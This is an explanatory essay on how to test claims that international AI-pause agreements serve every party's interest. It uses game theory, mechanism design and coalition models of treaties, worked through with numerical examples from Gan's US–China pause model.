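# Stress-testing incentive compatibility claims in AI governance proposals

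## What it means for a proposal to suit everyone's interests

Under many proposals for governing artificial intelligence, rival companies or governments would accept a common limit on how fast they build more capable systems. One plan, from September 2026, would have AI companies slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a plan for governments, in which the United States and China would pause work on the most capable systems in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. People who propose such plans often say that the limit would serve everyone who has to take part. Economists have a strict standard for such claims, called incentive compatibility. A set of rules is incentive compatible if each party does best for itself by following the rules or reporting truthfully, given what it expects of the others.

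"This is in everyone's interest" can mean at least three things. The first is mutual gain, where every party is better off if all comply than if nobody does. The second is that each party does better by joining than by taking its outside option, which is what it gets if it refuses or leaves. The third is that each party gains by complying even when it could cheat unseen. Mutual gain doesn't guarantee the other two, though it is easy to argue for mutual gain and assume they follow.

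### Two villages and a lake

In an invented example, two villages fish the same lake. If neither fishes in spring, the stock recovers and each village lands 6 tonnes a year. If both fish in spring, each lands 4. If only one does, it lands 8 and the other lands 2. Someone proposes a ban on spring fishing.

Mutual gain holds, since each village lands 6 tonnes if both sign and 4 if neither does. But if the closure binds any village that signs, whatever the other one does, village A does not gain by joining. It lands two tonnes less by signing, with 6 instead of 8 if B has signed and 2 instead of 4 if B hasn't. A also does not gain by complying if both villages have signed and nobody can see boats at night, because a village that keeps its word lands 6 tonnes and a village that fishes at night lands 8.

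Better drafting can give both villages a reason to sign. If the closure takes effect only once both have signed, a village gets 4 tonnes by refusing and 6 by signing, provided that both then keep the closure. But both would fish at night, and a village that foresees this expects only 4 tonnes from the agreement as well. The villages could hire a warden whose patrols make night fishing unprofitable. If each village gives up 1 tonne to fund the warden, it keeps 5, which is still better than 4. If each has to give up 3 tonnes, it keeps only 3, and both would rather have no agreement.

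The fix for cheating then removes the reason to join. Gan finds the same tension in a model of an AI pause, where the burden of enough monitoring to deter a secret advance can exceed what either country gains from cooperating. A defender of a proposal therefore has to pass every test with the same version of the deal, rather than assume light inspection when arguing that everyone would accept it and heavy inspection when arguing that it would stop cheating.

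### Games, dominant strategies and equilibria

The villages are playing a game in the technical sense. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) describes a game as the strategies open to each player and a payoff for each player from every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number for how much the player values what happens, which can differ from the physical outcome, such as tonnes of fish. A village that dreads a hungry winter may value the step from 2 tonnes to 4 far more than the step from 6 to 8. For an AI pause, the payoffs would have to cover at least money, control and the chance of a catastrophe.

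A strategy is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everybody, because the definition rules out only the gains a player could make alone.

Four letters, which Gan uses for an AI pause, cover every two-party case here. C is a party's payoff from mutual restraint. T is its payoff from its own unanswered breakout, a secret advance while the other side keeps to the agreed restraint. R is its payoff from a race, and S its payoff from restraint while the rival advances. In the lake example, with A's payoff first:

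| | B closes | B fishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A closes | 6, 6 (C, C) | 2, 8 (S, T) |
| A fishes | 8, 2 (T, S) | 4, 4 (R, R) |

When T is above C, C above R, and R above S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Fishing is dominant for both villages, the only equilibrium is that both fish, and both would prefer the outcome in which neither does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering the game. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The story of two prisoners under pressure to confess came from the mathematician Albert Tucker. (A warning for anyone who reads further: in much of this literature R stands for the reward from mutual cooperation, nearly the opposite of its meaning here.)

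A player in a prisoner's dilemma needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should race, and nobody has to compare one player's payoffs with another's. Both players can also end up racing when only one of them prefers to cheat. Suppose B, unlike A, would rather keep the closure than cheat on it, because B values a lone spring catch at only 5. A still fishes whatever B does. B knows this and prefers 4 to 2, so it fishes too. For AI agreements, this means that one government's sincere preference for restraint is little evidence that an agreement will hold, and the rival's payoffs need the same examination.

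If lone fishing is worth only 5 to both villages, C is above T while R is still above S, and the game becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. The name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, and the hare if the other won't. The villages' game likewise has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which neither does.

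### Why a good equilibrium may go unreached

In the stag-hunt version of the lake, nobody wants to cheat on a partner who complies. The closure can still fail, because closing alone has the lowest payoff. Let p be the probability A assigns to B closing. Closing then earns A an average of 6p + 2(1 − p), and fishing earns it 5p + 4(1 − p), so closing is better only if p is above two thirds. A could accept every argument for the closure, think it 60 per cent likely that B will go through with it, and still reasonably fish. If B reasons the same way, both will fish, which confirms their doubts about each other.

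The confidence that A needs is (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S)). A needs more confidence when S is lower, meaning that it is worse to be the only one who holds back, and less when T is lower. Distrust therefore does damage even where interests are nearly aligned. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes this point about AI companies, noting that those that distrust each other expect less cooperation in return for their own.

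Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes an AI race. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. By contrast, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous, even for the winner, that each state would rather cooperate than defect if the other cooperates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

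The whole disagreement is over whether T is above C, meaning that a government that secretly got ahead, with no response from its rival, would be better off than under mutual restraint. People who expect the breakout to end in disaster for everyone think it would be worse off, while those who expect it to bring lasting control at a tolerable risk think it would be better off. Game theory can't settle this, and governments will act on their own beliefs about it, which may differ.

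It is still useful to test proposals against the prisoner's dilemma, because it is a harder test than the stag hunt. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. A deal that works only in a stag hunt may be worth having, but it depends on a shared belief about danger, and its defenders should say so.

Showing that mutual restraint is an equilibrium does not show that it will happen. In Gan's model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is good enough to make mutual restraint one too. This problem is common in the design of rules. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) mentions a simple auction between one buyer and one seller that has infinitely many equilibria, some as good as the rules allow and some in which the parties gain nothing. In 1977 the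 economist Eric Maskin worked out when one can write rules under which every equilibrium is a good one, though AI proposals seldom need to go that far.

### Choosing the rules

Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested parties would bring it about, whereas game theory usually takes the rules as fixed and works out how players will behave. Leonid Hurwicz began the field in 1960 and added incentive compatibility in 1972. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) defines a plan as incentive compatible if honesty and obedience together form an equilibrium. Honesty matters because parties have private information, such as an AI company's true capability, and obedience matters because they can take hidden actions, such as a secret training run.

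Incentive compatibility comes in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, called dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, honesty is each party's best choice whatever the others do. The standard example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $100 to a bidder, who bids exactly that.

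- If the best rival bid is $80, the bidder wins, pays $80 and gains $20. A bid of $90 or $150 would have brought the same $20, and a bid of $70 would have lost the item.
- If the best rival bid is $110, the bidder loses and gains nothing. To win, it would have had to bid more than $110, pay $110 for something worth $100, and lose $10.

A lie never helps a bidder and sometimes hurts it, because its bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, call honest bidding "weakly" dominant here because some lies do no harm, as in the $80 case. If winners paid their own bids, this bidder would gain nothing by winning with an honest bid, so it would bid below its true value, by an amount that depends on its guesses about the others.

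Bayesian incentive compatibility is the weaker form. It requires only that honesty be each party's best choice on average, given its beliefs about the others and assuming they are honest. In an example from Myerson, a seller values an object at either $0 or $80, a buyer values it at either $100 or $20, and each thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between. A seller who values the object at $0 and says so will sell at $10 or $50 with equal chance, for an expected $30. If the same seller claims a value of $80, it sells half the time, at $90, for an expected $45. The seller does better by lying, so the rule is not Bayesian incentive compatible, even though it looks fair.

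Myerson fixes this by making the tough claim less rewarding. When only one side reports a tough value ($80 for the seller, $20 for the buyer), the trade goes ahead five times in six, at a price that leaves the tough side no profit. The soft seller now expects $33.33 whether honest or lying, and so gains nothing by lying. However, a trade that would have benefited both sides falls through one time in twelve. Myerson shows that no plan can do better if it must make honesty worthwhile and leave both sides free to refuse.

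The repaired rule also depends on secrecy. If the soft seller learned beforehand that the buyer had reported $100, it would earn about $67 on average by lying and $50 by telling the truth. States spy on each other, so a reporting scheme that is incentive compatible only in this Bayesian sense could fail as their spying improves.

These calculations represent free choice with the participation constraint, the condition that each party prefers joining the agreement to staying outside it. In Myerson's example, it rules out any price above $20 for the buyer who values the object at $20. The constraint is much harder to satisfy in large groups. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite's finding that when a shared project needs everyone's consent, the chance that the parties fund it tends to zero as their number grows. In one of their examples, this happens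 even though everybody knows that all could gain. The Academy offers a historical parallel in drainage and enclosure, which promised mutual gains in both England and France. English villages decided on them much earlier, arguably because French villages required unanimity, and this may explain part of England's faster growth in farm productivity between 1600 and 1800.

The revelation principle rules out most ways of getting around such limits with a cleverer treaty. Suppose the parties are in any equilibrium of any institution, including one that involves lies and evasions. A trustworthy mediator could ask each party in confidence for its true information, work out which lies that party would have told, run the original institution on those lies, and advise each party to do what it would have ended up doing. No party gains by deceiving the mediator, because the mediator would then be acting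 for that party in the original institution on false information. So any outcome that a set of rules can achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by a plan in which the parties report honestly and follow the advice they are given, and if no such plan can achieve an outcome, no other arrangement can.

### When nobody stands above the parties

Within a country, a designer of rules can use courts, taxes and compulsion, but governments can't force one another to join a treaty. Some of the best results in mechanism design depend on these powers. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found rules for shared projects that are fully efficient and balance the budget, but some people would rather opt out once they know their own situation, so the rules work only where participation is mandatory.

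The parties also lack the trustworthy mediator that the revelation principle assumes. If they could not reach an outcome even with a perfect mediator, they cannot reach it without one. But showing that they could reach it with a perfect mediator is not enough, because real inspectors and intelligence agencies must also be shown to be adequate substitutes.

Some AI proposals depend on an authority without emphasizing it. In the United Nations University's *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala borrows the rule that one person cuts a cake and the other picks a piece. Developers would disclose their systems' risks and suggest how to evaluate them, regulators would pick the strictest test, and honesty would become the developers' best policy. But the person picking a piece can see the whole cake, while a regulator may have only the developer's disclosure to go on. Unless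 the regulator has other ways to find risks, a developer that leaves out a danger may avoid the test that would have revealed it. The rule also works only if the regulator has power over the developer. Marwala acknowledges that companies might move to places with less oversight. When the parties are two governments, no one fills the regulator's role.

Hurwicz rejected the claim, sometimes made by economists, that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because no player gains by departing from it. That calculation usually covers only legal moves, whereas the "true game" also includes illegal ones. If a treaty requires each side to declare its data centres, the legal game is about what to declare, but the true game also includes building a data centre in secret. Hurwicz considered enforcement successful when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones.

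Hurwicz gave a fairly hopeful answer to the question of who guards the guards. In one of his examples, three guards form a circle in which the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. Two states that inspect each other form the smallest such circle. The arrangement works only if each state can see enough of what the other is doing and would act on what it saw. An agreement is self-enforcing if its parties keep it out of self-interest, with no higher authority to compel them. This is the only kind of agreement available to rival states.

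For such an agreement, "it suits everyone" breaks down into five conditions:

1. Joining: every party whose participation is necessary expects at least as much from the agreement, after paying its costs, as from its outside option.
2. Complying when unobserved: the chance of detection is high enough that a secret breakout is worth less than continued restraint.
3. Reporting truthfully: no party does better by misstating its capability, its costs or what its inspectors have found.
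4. Punishing violations: the threatened reaction to cheating is a credible response, one that the threatening party would still want to carry out when the time came.
5. Lasting: the other four conditions go on holding as AI capabilities and the supply of computing power grow.

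## Writing a proposal down as choices and payoffs

An analyst has to turn a policy text into a game before checking it against the five conditions. That takes judgement, and the same proposal can look good for everyone or bad for someone depending on whom the analyst counts as a player, which moves the analyst gives each player, and what the analyst assumes would happen without a deal.

### From a policy text to a game

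The pause that Gan studies comes from Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. During the later pause, each side declares its compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems), trains models only in audited clusters and makes its research transparent. Gan's game boils this down to five parts:

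1. Players: the government of the leading country and the government of the follower.
2. Moves: the leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly advances. If inspectors find a secret advance in time, the country that kept its word either restarts its own programme or goes on waiting.
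3. Information: neither country knows whether the other is pausing when it makes its own choice. Game theorists call such choices simultaneous, even if they happen months apart.
4. No deal: if the follower refuses, both countries race.
5. Payoffs: every path ends in C, T, R or S for each country, minus what it paid for monitoring.

A government in this game can't cheat a little, slow down instead of stopping, or call off a breakout it has begun. Gan accepts these limits to keep the game small enough to solve.

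The list of moves needs the closest reading because writers on AI mean different things by restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lets each country choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. In its model, neither country can decline to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, and exactly one is certain to succeed. The results therefore bear on how carefully rivals would build AGI and much less on whether a pause would hold. Roussel and colleagues let states pause, but one of the two still wins eventually, only more safely. Goldstein and Salib argue that the best path for both the United States and China is to back a single AI lab together. A table whose only moves are "pause" and "advance"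 omits that option, so a proof that pausing beats racing leaves open whether pausing beats a joint lab.

Once the moves are fixed, an analyst can often rank the outcomes before putting numbers on them. One scenario in *GT-HarmBench* ranks the outcomes of a limit on autonomous weapons. If both sides keep the limit, they have rough military parity and less risk of accidental escalation, which is "solid but not dominant". The best outcome for either side is to accelerate alone and gain a decisive edge, and the worst is to be the only one keeping the limit. If both accelerate, they end up in an expensive and dangerous arms race. This ranking makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the writer had thought that a drone swarm deployed by only one side was likely to misfire disastrously, parity would have ranked first and the game would have been a stag hunt.

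### Who counts as a player

A party belongs in the game if its choices could make the agreement fail. Two-government models often leave out such parties. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argues that AI control needs time to keep up with advances in AI, and that the United States and China can help create that time. Everybody might benefit from it, but AI companies and their investors would give up revenue to provide it. Chip makers might lose sales, and inspectors who count chips would want the chip makers' records.

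The companies that must carry out a proposal may rank the outcomes differently from their governments. A government could sincerely prefer a pause while its companies prefer a race. A company can't lose more in a disaster than it can pay, and Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies may therefore give too little weight to catastrophic failures. Abraham and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that countries guide what their firms do. That may be reasonable for a government with tight control over its industry, but a proposal that relies on this assumption should explain where the control comes from.

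Governments are also made up of people with different interests. Roussel and colleagues list "nested games" inside countries among their model's omissions. Their example is the American presidential election every four years, which rewards choices that bring quick benefits even when they hurt the country later.

A list of players that leaves out affected people can also make a cartel look good for everyone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out that a price war is a collective action problem for the competing companies, which would all earn more if they all kept prices up, but that it benefits their customers. A joint slowdown by AI companies could likewise benefit every company involved. Whether it benefits anyone else depends on how much harm it prevents and how much useful technology it delays.

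A writer can also remove a player from the game. *America First*, an essay on Substack, starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model and raises the possibility that the United States could slow down alone. If China couldn't overtake it, the United States wouldn't need an agreement. How long that would work depends on the size of the lead. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so the United States could take a short pause without an agreement, but not a long one.

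### Gan's payoffs

Gan builds all four payoffs from a few inputs. Y is what a country gains from surviving, whoever is in control, and is set at 1. Z is the extra value of strategic control, set at 4. The two countries split control equally if both pause or both advance, and a country that advances while the other pauses takes all of it. A catastrophe destroys both Y and Z. Its probability is 0.1 if neither country advances, 0.2 if one does and 0.4 if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

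Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, times what the country would then have, minus its costs:

- C (both pause) = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T (own unanswered breakout) = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R (both race) = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S (pausing while the rival advances) = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The payoffs rank T > C > R > S, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A breakout doubles the risk of catastrophe compared with a joint pause and costs more, but the party that breaks out gets all of the control instead of half.

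Gan chose all of these values as examples, and says that no evidence guides Y and Z. The units are arbitrary, since doubling Y, Z and both costs would double every payoff and leave the game unchanged. But the ratios matter, and here a country values full control four times as much as survival without any control. The risks are meant to be those that governments perceive.

The same formulas could include other consequences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, which would lower R. The blogger josefely (2026) writes in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that many people who know little about AI safety want a slowdown for everyday reasons such as lost jobs. A government that listened to them would assign a lower payoff to advancing.

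### What happens without a deal

With these numbers, each country gains 1.5 (C minus R) from a joint pause if the alternative is a race. If China would instead hold back even without an agreement, the United States would get 3.2 without a deal and 2.5 with one, so it would lose 0.7 by signing.

The evidence on this is mixed. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the case for an American race assumes, among other things, that some other actor is racing or is likely to. If China doesn't plan to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent need to do so. But Roussel and colleagues report a counterexample from the American Enterprise Institute, another US think tank. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence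 with more than $53 billion of investment. A government and its largest companies may want different things, and the outside option depends on what both would do.

A proposer can also change the outside option on purpose. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If such a threat takes 0.5 off what China would get by refusing, China's gain from signing rises from 1.5 to 2.0, though the pause itself is worth no more to China than before. The claim that both countries gain by signing would be accurate, but part of China's gain would be relief from an American threat.

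### Changing one input at a time

Nobody knows the right inputs, so it helps to see which ones determine the game. The results below are this reference's own calculations from Gan's formulas. Each changes one input for both countries and keeps the others at Gan's values.

If only the value of control, Z, varies, then C = 0.7 + 0.45Z, T = 0.8Z, R = 0.3Z − 0.2, and S stays at 0.6. T is greater than C when Z is above 2, and R is greater than S when Z is above about 2.67. The table gives an example from each of the three ranges, plus one in which Z is back at 4 and a lone breakout is riskier.

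| Inputs | C | T | R | S | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z = 1 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Restraint is dominant |
| Z = 2.4 | 1.78 | 1.92 | 0.52 | 0.60 | Chicken |
| Z = 4 (Gan's example) | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Z = 4, lone-breakout risk 0.4 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Stag hunt |

With Z below 2, a government would hold back whatever its rival did, and an agreement would have little left to do.

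Between 2 and about 2.67 the game is chicken, in which each side does best by advancing if the other holds back, and by holding back if the other advances. The name comes from two drivers speeding towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If neither side randomises, the game has two equilibria, each with one side advancing and the other holding back. *GT-HarmBench* pairs chicken with brinkmanship, because each side wants to convince the other that it will not give way.

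Advancing is dominant when Z is above 2.67. Gan's value of 4 is well above that, but halving it to 2 would put the game at the edge of the range where restraint is dominant.

The last row of the table changes the risk of a lone breakout. T falls to C when that risk reaches 0.34, a large increase from 0.2, and above 0.34 the game is a stag hunt. Gan also assumes that a lone breakout is no more dangerous than a full race, which caps the risk at 0.4. Even at 0.4, by the formula from the lake example, a government would hold back only if it were at least two thirds sure that its rival would too.

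Here are the ranges for all the inputs except the control shares:

| Input (Gan's value) | Prisoner's dilemma | Otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival value Y (1) | Below 3 | Chicken from 3 to 8, then restraint is dominant |
| Control value Z (4) | Above 2.67 | Chicken from 2 to 2.67; below 2, restraint is dominant |
| Risk if neither advances (0.1) | Any value below 0.2 | |
| Risk if one advances (0.2) | Below 0.34 | Stag hunt |
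| Risk if both advance (0.4) | Below 0.53 | Chicken |
| Cost of advancing (0.8) | Below 1.2 | Chicken from 1.2 to 1.5, then restraint is dominant |
| Cost of pausing (0.2) | Any value up to 0.8 | |

Making the pause perfectly safe would not remove the temptation to cheat, since C would rise only to 2.8 and T is 3.2. Making the pause free would not remove it either. Convincing both governments that a race is more dangerous than they thought does not produce a stag hunt, because it lowers R but does not change T. Each government becomes more reluctant to join a race but stays just as keen to be the only one advancing. An argument about danger can make restraint the best reply to restraint only if it also applies to a lone breakout.

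Countries of unequal strength can face different games. Suppose that one country expects 70 per cent of control and the other 30, both in a pause and in a race. If its rival pauses, the stronger country slightly prefers to pause too, by 3.22 to 3.2, while the weaker one strongly prefers to break out, by 3.2 to 1.78. Roussel and colleagues find a similar region in their own model, which they call "Subversion", where the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

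### The dispute over which game it is

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They grant the two main assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine even nuclear deterrence. The other is that states are well informed and act rationally to protect their own survival.

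If both are true, they say, a rival that saw an American project nearing success would regard the project as a threat to its existence and might attack. It might also steal the work, which would shrink the lead. A system that could defeat the world's armies would endanger its own makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very fast to get so far ahead, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. If the makers kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, including the liberal democracy the race was supposed to protect.

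Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0. (Their printed table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these numbers, a government needs to be only 11 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, which fits their view that verification could be far from perfect. The threshold is this low because C is five times T, and they do not present these numbers as estimates.

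Their three dangers do not all lower T. An attack by the rival would be a response, so it makes an unanswered breakout less likely but doesn't reduce its value. Concentration of power would be terrible for citizens, but the leaders who decide whether to break out might be the people who gain that power. Loss of control most clearly lowers T, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is. They make a good case that R is low, but whether T is below C depends on how dangerous a government thinks its project would be without a rival close behind.

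*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for when the race becomes a stag hunt. It measures payoffs relative to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. W is the gain from winning, D is the loss from catastrophe, and p is the chance that whoever builds superintelligence causes a catastrophe. A lone builder's expected payoff is (1 − p)W − pD. The race becomes a stag hunt when this is negative, which happens when p is above W / (W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. It is 1 per cent if catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and 50 per cent if the two are equal. The post describes nine as a conservative figure.

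Gan's inputs imply a much lower ratio, with catastrophe only 1.5 times as bad as winning is good. Compared with a safe pause, winning adds 2 (the other half of control) and catastrophe takes away 3 (survival and the country's own half). To make catastrophe nine times as bad with control (Z) still at 4, survival (Y) would have to be 16 instead of 1. Gan and the post arrive at different games at similar levels of risk largely because Gan values control at four times survival, while the post in effect values survival at four times control.

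The formula also undercuts a popular argument for racing, that it would be terrible if China won, because it doesn't include how bad it is to lose. Fear of losing lowers S, so a government needs more assurance that its rival will hold back before it does the same, but this fear gives it no reason to cheat on a rival it knows is holding back. That reason comes from the wish to be ahead, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

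A country may still race out of fear if it has no assurance that its rival will hold back. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction, it builds. It would no longer want to if it believed China's chance of building was below 10 per cent.

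The main reply to this is that governments act on the risk they perceive and may value control very highly. Abraham and colleagues weigh the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks, and conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the dangers. They mention the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which stresses national leadership. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that the benefit of winning could be as large as the harm from a catastrophe, or larger, and that a leader who hopes superintelligence will prevent death from ageing may believe their survival depends on speed. The post's author answers that few government decision-makers think about life extension.

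The more a country values control, the higher the risk of disaster must be before it prefers restraint, but there is a limit. In Gan's formulas, doubling Z to 8 raises the lone-breakout risk at which restraint becomes the better reply from 34 to 43 per cent. However large Z gets, that threshold never passes 55 per cent, because a breakout can at most double a country's share of control. So even a government that wants control above everything else would prefer a joint pause if it believed that a lone breakout had more than a 55 per cent chance of ending in disaster. There is hardly any public evidence that a government believes the risk is that high.

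Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are moving in this direction. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the eleven countries that, with the European Union, had agreed by May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes. These steps show concern, but none required a government to give up a capability it wanted. The LessWrong post relies mostly on the views of company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and the author concludes that, given these estimates, they should consider cooperation with China possible. But any agreement would be between governments, and the post's only evidence of the Chinese government's view is a mention of "loss of control" in a speech by Xi Jinping.

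One model can support nearly every position in the dispute, depending on the values put into it. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends largely on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win. For two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little doubt about the technology, their formulas imply that both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a stag hunt, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also reports that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a model of the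 race could create conditions for cooperation.

Which remedies can work depends on the choice of game. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that others will cooperate, a higher C, a higher S, a lower T and a lower R. They were writing about companies, which cooperate by keeping up an acceptable investment in safety while still competing on everything else. Fines and legal liability, for example, lower the value of cutting corners. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, trust alone doesn't lead to cooperation, because a government that is certain its rival will hold back still gets 3.2 by breaking out and 2.5 by holding back.

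Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. In a stag hunt, that confidence is also sufficient to make restraint rational. In a prisoner's dilemma, the "enforceable brakes" that Wagman proposes would have to change each government's own payoff from cheating, as well as its opinion of the other side. In chicken, reassurance makes restraint less likely, because, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note, more trust reduces the incentive to cooperate in such games. With Z at 2.4, a government would hold back only if it thought the chance of its rival doing the same was below about 36 per cent.

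## Whether the necessary parties will join

A government can believe that a pause would leave everyone better off and still stay out, because the others might pause without it. Economists have studied this problem most closely in environmental treaties, which have to be self-enforcing. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models how many countries would sign such a treaty.

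### Ten countries, four members

Suppose ten identical countries can each pay 1 to cut pollution, and each cut is worth 0.3 to every country, including the one that makes it. No country would act alone, because it would pay 1 for a benefit of 0.3. If all ten acted, each would pay 1 and receive 3, a net gain of 2.

Now let some of them form a coalition whose members act together as long as it pays for them. Three members would each pay 1 for 0.9, so they wouldn't act. Larger coalitions would:

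| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member would get by leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | | 2.7 |

If one member left a coalition of four, the coalition would collapse, because the other three would no longer cover their costs. The leaver would lose its 0.2, so it stays. If one member left a coalition of five, the other four would carry on. The leaver would save 1, lose only the 0.3 from its own cut, and end up with 1.2 instead of 0.5. Members of every larger coalition would also gain 0.7 by leaving, and no outsider wants to join the four, so only a coalition of four is stable. Each of the six outsiders then gets six times as much as each member, and the ten countries together get 8 out of a possible 20.

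Barrett's own models are more elaborate, but their results are about as bleak. One works out the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the response of the outsiders together. In the other, countries deal with each other indefinitely and can use only punishments that they would not later agree to call off. In both models, when many countries share the resource, treaties improve little on what countries would do without them. According to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, a later working paper, the standard version of the theory never yields more than three signatories. The paper gets much larger coalitions by adding international trade to the model, but it says that a larger membership is an improvement only if emissions also fall further.

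The theory also has the perverse implication that the stable coalition is larger when full cooperation is worth less. If each cut were worth 0.6 instead of 0.3, two countries would be enough to make acting worthwhile, so the stable coalition would shrink to two, even though full cooperation would be worth 5 to each country. If each cut were worth only 0.15, the stable coalition would have seven members, but full cooperation would be worth just 0.5 to each country.

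A penalty can change this. If a country that leaves the full group of ten loses 0.7 in some other way, it no longer gains by leaving, and if it loses more than that, it is worse off. Lost trade is the obvious candidate, and the size of the loss depends on how many countries have joined. Suppose an outsider loses 0.1 for each member that stops trading with it. When there are four members, an outsider gets 0.8 by staying out and 0.5 by joining, so it stays out. When there are eight, it gets 1.6 by staying out and 1.7 by joining, so it joins. There are then two stable outcomes, a coalition of four and a coalition of ten. A clause that delays the treaty until eight countries have signed would get the countries from the first to the second.

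Free riding may be less of a problem for AI than for pollution, because if a single country's system could cause a global catastrophe, restraint by nine countries out of ten might achieve very little. Suppose each country gets 3 if all ten act and nothing if one doesn't. A member that leaves then goes from a net gain of 2 to 0, so no country can free ride. But any of the ten could refuse to sign until the others paid it, so the number of countries that are really necessary matters a lot. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, suggests that climate negotiators would do better with the twenty or so largest emitters than with the whole United Nations. For the most capable AI systems the list is much shorter, with the United States and China at the top, followed by the few countries that make advanced chips or host large data centres.

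### Kyoto and Montreal

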